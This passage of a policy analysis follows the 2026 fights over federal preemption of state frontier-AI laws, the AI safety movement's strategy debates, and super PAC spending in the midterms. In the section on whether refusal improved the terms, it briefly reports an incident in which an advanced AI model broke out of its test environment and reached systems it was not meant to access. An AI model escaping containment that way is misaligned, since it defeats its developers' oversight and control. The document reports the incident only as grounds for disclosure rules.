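The opposition looked much like the coalition against the 2025 ban. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, rejected any limit on states' power to protect workers. The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also objected to the preemption. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states sent Congress a letter asking it to reject the preemption. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Michael Moore's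 office. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion.

The public probably favoured some kind of law. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. These answers do not show what people thought of replacing state laws with a federal one.

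ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI both criticized the draft, although it addressed the dangers of advanced AI that they campaign about. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that it would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He added that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, so he was judging the draft partly by what it offered other members of the coalition.

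Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who liked the draft, sees two tactical decisions behind the refusal in *The Flood*. He writes that the safety groups expected better offers as more states passed laws and more voters cared about AI. He adds that they had committed to the alliance that beat the 2025 ban, and most of its members would never give up state powers in return for AI safety rules alone.

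This is a critic's account, but the timing supports it. MacKenzie announced in *Voters Warn Trahan* that ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and three other groups began collecting signatures against Trahan's plan in May. Trahan had said publicly that she was working on preemption, but nobody outside the negotiations could yet weigh the published safety rules against it.

### The advertisements against Trahan

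ARI launched two ads in Trahan's district on 1 June, three days before the draft came out. MassterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes them and puts the cost at six figures. One showed film of 1960s civil rights marches, then claimed that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan was taking their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a boy's suicide and a school shooting in which chatbots were allegedly involved. Leicht adds that one of the ads ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

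In MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, Carson described the campaign as a way to mobilise "a broad coalition of constituents". The advertisements appealed to parents and civil rights supporters, and according to Leicht, they did not discuss the draft's safety rules.

The advertisements also overstated the threat. In a newspaper article, Carson himself accepted that the draft preserved general laws and many state rules that apply to AI after its release. Trahan said the draft took the toughest state laws and made them national. But the advertisements had some basis, because on Bullock's reading the preemption clause might have covered state laws on chatbots and on automated decisions about people.

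The columnist Jon Keller called the advertisements character assassination. He pointed out that Trahan had called the 2025 ban "morally bankrupt" and faced only token opposition for re-election. He doubted that the ads could achieve much beyond alienating an ally or warning others not to work with Republicans.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026) also pressed her, publishing a poll of 637 likely voters in her district in which large majorities opposed her plans. It polled them in May, before the bill existed, so they could respond only to a description of it. On 17 June local groups, including Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center, sent her a letter of protest. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described this opposition as a preview of the trouble awaiting liberal Democrats who work with Republicans on technology.

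### Whether to take the deal

Supporters of the deal thought the federal government urgently needed people who could regulate advanced AI. Leicht argued that the draft would start building that capacity, while waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better would lose time. Bullock agreed about the need. He thought serious regulation might become necessary within two years and that only the federal government could carry it out. He also thought the government could not hire and train the staff in a few months.

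A federal agency could address a weakness in the Illinois audits. Developers there will choose and pay their own auditors, so lenient auditors may win more business. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. Under the draft, CAISI could set standards for auditors and revoke the licences of those who failed to meet them.

The argument grew stronger on 12 June, eight days after the draft's release, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock did not say whether the decision was wise, but he objected that officials had improvised it, using powers designed for other purposes and without giving the company a fair process.

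Even so, he concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He worried less about losing existing state laws than about losing those states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks would be clearer. States had passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so preemption could leave the country with 2026 rules as the technology advanced. The sponsors had tried to limit this danger by ending preemption after three years. The draft's safety and audit rules would have ended then too, unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

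Both sides worried about how fast AI was advancing. If the next three years are the dangerous ones, the government needs expertise now, but this is also a bad time to stop states from responding. The choice depended on whether Congress would update its own rules during those years. Its record on AI gave little reason to expect that, although the draft would have created an agency that could update some of those rules without a new law.

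Bullock suggested a compromise in which Congress would displace state laws only on subjects the federal law covered. He expected most of the AI safety community, and perhaps the child-safety groups, to support such a bill or at least stop opposing it.

The choice may have made little difference to the draft's chances. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, wrote that AI safety advocates would not determine whether it passed. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Leicht thought it would probably have failed anyway.

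An example with invented scores shows why the June draft's poor prospects favoured refusing to support it. Suppose a safety group scores the present situation at 4 out of 10, the June draft at 8, and a better law next year at 10. If the draft fails, the group sees a 50 percent chance of the better law, so failure is worth 7 on average. The draft has a 5 percent chance of passing without the group's support and a 10 percent chance with it. But supporting it would anger the group's allies and cut the chance of the better law to 45 percent.

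Refusing is then worth about 7.05 and supporting the draft about 6.8. If the group's support could have raised the draft's chance of passing to 50 percent, supporting it would have been worth about 7.35. So a group that prefers the deal to the average result of waiting can still have good reason to oppose it if party leaders will block it anyway.

### The July bill

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. They put the draft's other parts into smaller bills, 11 of which the House Science Committee approved in July. The whole draft might have had to go through as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

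The bill narrowed preemption roughly as Bullock had suggested. The summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that states could not impose new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. It named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets but preserved state laws that protect children.

Unlike the draft, the bill also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which might have prevented some improvised decisions like the one in June.

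*Congress moves at tech pace* (Parshall, 2026) compares the two texts. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations now had to report, even if it had no revenue, which closed a gap for well-funded start-ups. Licensed auditors would continuously assess about five of the largest companies, and a somewhat larger group would need an annual audit.

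But the bill omitted the draft's whistleblower protections and provided no money for the new office that would run the system. It also had no clause making preemption depend on the federal rules staying in force, so if a court found that the reporting rules violated free speech, the state laws could stay blocked with nothing in their place.

The revision still won over several critics. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the *ICYMI* release from Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped run the petition in May, said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft but still had important problems. Trahan's office collected the last two comments in *What They're Saying*, so they are not a fair sample of opinion.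 But they show that narrower preemption could divide the opponents, as Cruz had tried to do in 2025 by offering exemptions to Blackburn.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the revisions but objected that preemption would begin at once, while the new system of auditors would take years to set up. The preemption also no longer had a three-year limit, which ARI could reasonably regard as a serious loss because the limit would have given states a fixed date for getting their powers back.

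### Floor preemption

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. Instead, on 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a different bill. It would use floor preemption, which lets state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. It would also require developers to disclose their use of AI to build new AI models with little human involvement, and to submit that use to audits. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

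| | June draft | H.R. 9925 in July | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only those less protective than the federal law |
| Audits of the largest developers | Every six months, by licensed auditors | Every year, plus continuous assessment by licensed auditors | Adds audits of AI used to build new AI |
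| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours | Covers more incidents |
| Obernolte's position | Co-author | Co-author | Had not agreed |

If the final law keeps the 72-hour deadline, it would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. Other state laws would be harder to compare with the federal one. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone had been hurt, which is faster than the federal rule but covers fewer incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law protects people more. Trahan had not yet released the full text, which might answer it.

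Floor preemption would give companies much less of what they want. A developer that met a strict federal standard would already be doing most of what the weaker state laws require, so losing those laws would spare it little beyond duplicate paperwork. It would still have to follow every stricter state law. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A floor largely would not create one, which may explain why Obernolte hesitated.

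### Did refusing improve the terms?

Criticism of the draft probably explains the July improvements. The midterms cannot, because the sponsors made the changes more than three months before the vote. Trahan had said from the start that the text was open to change, and her office attributed the narrower preemption to seven weeks of comments. But the critics used different methods. Public Knowledge opposed the draft while offering to work on it, and Bullock proposed specific changes. ARI also ran advertisements and organised letters. The public record does not show whether constructive criticism would have moved Trahan as far without that pressure.

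A dangerous incident in the week the sponsors introduced the bill also helped. An advanced AI model broke out of its developer's test environment and reached systems it should not have been able to access. In a statement released by Lori Trahan's office, Houchin cited the incident as the kind of event that companies should have to disclose.

The election better explains the November outline. Before the election, Trahan needed Republican leaders to allow a House vote. From January her own party would control the schedule, and many Democrats had objected to preemption. The safety groups' refusal may still have mattered, because they had helped make preemption unpopular among Democrats before the party won.

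The groups were right that better terms would come. They came in less than six months, but only in a proposal, and Congress had still not enacted any of them. The refusal probably caused little delay up to December, since few people expected the June draft to pass. State frontier laws stayed in force in the meantime. The bigger loss so far may be Obernolte's support. He had chosen to work with a Democrat on binding safety rules, and he chairs the House Republicans' policy committee.

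His support still matters after the election. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes to end debate on most bills, and then President Trump's signature. Leicht also fears that the advertisements will discourage other legislators who care about AI safety but disagree with the coalition on other subjects. Trahan was not driven away and moved closer to her critics, but nobody can count the legislators who decided not to get involved.

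### Plans for the next Congress

H.R. 9925 will expire with this Congress, so Trahan will have to introduce a new bill. It will compete with one that Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined in November.

Beyer also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. More than two dozen members had joined by 1 December. They plan to help write and advance AI bills, and to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to investigate when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. A caucus cannot approve or block a bill, but this one could give a safety bill supporters from both parties even if Obernolte and Trahan do not reach agreement.

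Democrats have not settled who will handle such bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers.

Doug Fiefia, whose frontier bill failed in Utah after the White House opposed it, plans to bring it back in 2027. He signed the state legislators' letter against the June draft, but he told the panel on 1 December that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he might accept some narrow preemption. H.R. 9925 as introduced would have blocked the core of his bill. Under Trahan's outline, Utah could enforce any part that was stricter than the federal law.

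## The dispute over building a mass movement for AI safety

AI safety groups were relying on unions and child-safety groups for most of their public support when they rejected the June 2026 federal draft. People in the field disagree about whether to build their own popular movement and what else might give them political weight.

### Three strategies

Supporters of a mass movement want to unite people who worry about AI for different reasons. PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt the development of more capable models, calls itself a big tent. Felix de Simone, one of its US organisers, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that anyone can join for any reason, as long as they accept the group's solution.

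In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, describes a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and the eldest wants to leave college for construction work. Sherman thinks a movement should appeal to all of them. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money unless they ally with people who have votes. Skocpol made a similar case for grassroots support after the climate bill failed.

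In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 essay, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that a badly run movement would endanger the field's two assets, its credibility with experts and genuine public support. He prefers research, negotiation and close work with officials. Insiders working this way helped to win President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of the Act.

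Leicht thinks experts need political support, and he would get it from many narrow organisations, each speaking for its own constituency. His model is Encode, which began as a youth group and made progress by campaigning against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Other groups could speak for artists or workers.

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht also wants some safety groups to be openly Republican and others openly left-wing, with separate bodies for research, lobbying and protest. A group that campaigns with unions and a group that advises security officials would each be more credible if people saw them as separate. Safety organisations now share the blame for one another's failures. He thinks most suffered when SB 1047 failed, although only some had staked their reputations on it.

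### Leicht's case against a movement

A movement may be too slow to change its demands. People join for a particular policy and can see any change as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different complaints, but its leaders could not redirect that support to other issues. AI safety experts keep revising what they want. Leicht points out that a movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. Modest policies such as whistleblower protection go out of date more slowly, but they do not draw large crowds.

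State legislation suggests that the policy demands are more stable than this. SB 1047 in 2024 and the Illinois law of 2026 both included safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Legislators can update the technical thresholds without consulting a mass movement.

More sweeping demands may become outdated sooner. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to speed up AI research, according to Crowell & Moring. Two months later, the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was already speeding up development at Anthropic (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). If meeting that criterion alone were enough to classify a model as superintelligent, the ban might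 cover existing models, and its supporters would have to decide whether they wanted that.

Leicht also doubts that a movement could tell whether it was winning. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, which let them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits while staying focused on their goal. AI safety campaigners would have no such measure of extinction risk. Some apparent victories could even be harmful. If public pressure led companies to keep their best models for internal use, campaigners might celebrate while the danger grew where the public couldn't see it.

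Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says that climate groups with very different tactics hold together because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She thinks AI groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. But climate campaigners can also measure temperatures and emissions, so the comparison partly supports Leicht. Some states now require incident reports, which may give AI campaigners something to count, though a rise in reports could mean either more danger or better reporting.

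Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But the campaign took two decades to end the slave trade and about three more to end slavery, which is too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

Larger causes could also take over the movement. Environmental groups and unions have more members and more lobbyists than AI safety groups, so they would probably decide what to give up in a negotiation. In spring 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its profits and stop it from raising electricity bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticises the bill for defining neither "safe" nor "effective", and describes safety advocates as a very junior partner in the coalition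 against AI.

McCoy answers that Congress will pass some kind of AI law, and that safety advocates will have no part in shaping it unless they organise. Extinction alone would be difficult to campaign on. In an October 2026 poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs. Only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any danger in the poll.

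But a third of the public is a substantial base, and the larger causes have not pushed the subject aside so far. The Sanders–Casar bill dealt with superintelligence directly, and Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a similar ban. Keeping the subject on the agenda will be harder if Democrats have to drop part of an AI bill to pass the rest.

Finally, Leicht worries that organised support would look manufactured. He thinks senators took the calls against the 2025 ban on state AI laws seriously because they believed the anger was genuine. A senator who hears from 5,000 people assumes that many others feel the same way. If a foundation recruited and trained those 5,000, their calls are much weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks. Supporters of a movement reply that a vote counts no matter who mobilised the voter.

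Funding can damage a coalition. Some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition in 2026 after learning that OpenAI was funding it. Still, legislators now have better evidence of public opinion than phone calls, because in November 2026 voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Those votes would be hard to dismiss as the work of a few foundations.

### When allies use the same word for different aims

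Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez both used the word "existential" when they announced their data-centre bill. Sanders meant that AI might kill everyone, while Ocasio-Cortez was talking about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and the cost of electricity. People in AI safety sometimes call this a conflationary alliance, one whose members seem to agree because they use the same word for different things.

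"Safety" can cause the same confusion. A parent may take it to mean that a chatbot will not encourage self-harm, while a researcher may take it to mean that people can still shut a model down. Suppose both join a rally for AI safety, and the legislature responds by requiring chatbots to check users' ages. Only the parent has gained anything, but the bill's sponsor can claim to have given the whole crowd what it asked for. Leicht expects vague public support to produce this kind of law, because such support rewards legislators for doing whatever is easiest.

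PauseAI avoids some of this by asking members to agree on the solution instead of the problem. But even "pause" is ambiguous. Protesters in San Francisco in March 2026 wanted chief executives to promise to stop if all their competitors did, while the data-centre bill would have stopped construction in one country regardless of what other countries did. Allies could find these differences early by asking one another which bill would satisfy them. The coalition against the 2025 ban did not need to do this, since its members only had to oppose the same clause.

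### Do radical groups help or harm moderates?

Most movements have a radical flank, whose members use tactics that others in the movement reject. Rogers says a radical flank can help the whole movement by drawing attention to the subject, or discredit it, particularly if people turn to violence. Her example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But based on its research, Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation much more prominent and so helping moderate groups win policy changes. Gas prices were also rising steeply when the protests began in 2021, which gave people another reason to care about insulation.

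Leicht judges the climate protests more harshly. He calls the actions of Extinction Rebellion, another disruptive protest group, counterproductive, and says they hurt some groups known mainly for caring about the climate, but not those with a more distinct focus. He accepts that much research finds radicals can benefit moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate. But he doubts that AI safety groups could ever look separate, since many share the same funders.

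The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him. It was trying to distance itself from him after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

A more serious case followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

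The attack did not cause an obvious backlash against regulation. The following month, the Illinois House passed its frontier AI law with no votes against it. The attack may still have done harm, since either that law or the June federal draft might have been stronger without it. Transformer also argues that a movement could make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do. Decades of climate activism have not produced a wave of attacks on oil executives.

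### Protests and meetings in 2026

The AI safety protests stayed small. The San Francisco march, held outside Anthropic's office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had said earlier that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". A few activists in the United States, Britain and India had gone on hunger strike in 2025, including one who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office.

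Organisers also tried to connect existing groups. People from the left and right met privately in New Orleans, and in March faith groups, unions and other organisations issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, organised the declaration. Transformer, which has published much of the case for a movement, discloses that the institute also funds its publisher.

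Public concern about AI grew a great deal in 2026, but these activities were too small to explain much of it. Voters also had rising electricity bills, local fights over data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks to react to. An organised movement might have directed that concern towards frontier models or made it easier to dismiss, and it is unclear from the year's events which would have happened.

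### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Most of the money in AI politics went into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state laws.

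Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores was far from leading the race when the attacks began, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought they had helped his campaign.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran the advertisements against Trahan. Anthropic gave Public First $40 million, half of the $80 million the network had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

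Public First spent $15 million to support Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a slightly lower count by The Intercept, which found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in primaries, or 42 percent, went on this one candidate.

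Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. The result is weak evidence that the attacks worked, because Lasher had been the favourite from the start and Bores had more money behind him than against him. It also does not clearly show that voters rejected AI regulation, since Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending had made AI a more prominent issue. Leicht saw a worse effect, with party leaders starting to advise members to avoid the subject.

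Leading the Future won but lost donor support as a result. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the network had spent against Bores, after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself. The network received no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

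### The midterm results

Each network could claim success in November.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Light federal rules instead of state ones | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected by NDTV Profit's count | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The group began backing such candidates in the March primaries, when it spent nearly $750,000 on a Texas Republican who won comfortably, while Public First spent $1.6 million on a North Carolina race that its candidate narrowly won.

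Leading the Future did badly in harder contests. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the group's network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans in Montana and North Carolina whom Leading the Future had backed with more than $500,000 each also lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law.

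*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports a broader count, in which the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. The count combines the two industries' money, so it does not show either AI network's own record.

These results cannot show that AI policy decided the races. Democrats won almost everywhere, so a network that backed Republicans in close contests was bound to lose many of them. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that the Democrats Public First backed did better than the Republicans it backed. The networks also chose whom to support, so their candidates were not a fair sample.

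Candidates who won did not always support their donors' policies either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor, who came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

AI mattered to many voters but was the main issue for hardly any of them. More than half of voters told CBS in its exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor, but fewer than 0.5 percent named either as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll before the election (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). The CBS question allowed voters to choose as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten chose government corruption, and roughly as many chose the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

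Opposition to data centres did not necessarily determine how people voted. Most people who opposed having one nearby voted Democratic, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed them too and still voted mainly for Republicans. A voter who dislikes a data centre because of its water use may have no view on audits of frontier models.

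Campaigns evidently thought AI could help them. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, and an advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have enough committed supporters to swing elections. The comparison may be right, but the exit polls do not yet show that AI has such a group. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

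### One fund or many?

Leicht thinks the Bores race shows the danger of relying on one large safety fund. If everyone knows which fund represents AI safety, its opponents know whom to attack, and each side has to stop the other from claiming a victory, so both end up spending in the same districts. He adds that opponents can often cancel out a campaign for a fraction of its cost. With many funds, each speaking to different voters, opponents would have no single enemy to raise money against.

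Splitting money among more funds and candidates does not by itself make it harder to oppose. Suppose a safety fund spends $10 million on one candidate, and its opponents can cancel the effect with $4 million. If ten funds instead each spent $1 million on a different candidate, the opponents would need $400,000 per race at the same ratio, which is still $4 million in all.

Opponents who defeat a famous champion of AI safety might frighten other legislators who are thinking of writing a similar bill. The defeat of ten little-known candidates who campaigned on different issues in different districts would be a much weaker warning. Leicht's argument therefore applies most strongly to a prominent fund that backs a prominent candidate.

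Defenders of a single strategy reply that somebody has to answer an attack like the one on Bores, or the AI industry will gain a reputation for ending its critics' careers. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, already had that reputation. A dozen small funds might each leave the response to the others, which is Olson's free-rider problem again.

In 2026 the funds' goals seem to have mattered more than their number. Leading the Future attacked first, and Public First emerged in response. More safety funds appeared after Bores lost, and they were willing to confront their opponents. Guardrails Alliance launched in June specifically to counter Leading the Future. It spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates Leading the Future favoured, and both candidates lost. The industry also had several funds, including one from Meta and another that planned to spend over $100 million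 on Republicans.

One large fund is probably more likely to provoke counter-spending than many smaller ones, but only if the smaller ones are independent of each other. Funds that share donors or pick the same enemy give opponents almost as clear a target as a single large fund does. Public First is particularly exposed because half its money came from one AI company.

Separate funds may be more useful for winning votes in Congress than for avoiding a fight. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that anyone serious about regulation should build a broad coalition to reach 60 votes in the Senate. A Republican who distrusts Anthropic, unions and the Democratic Party might still listen to a conservative group worried about national security. Public First has a Republican arm, but several candidates it backed lost, so they will not be voting on bills in 2027.
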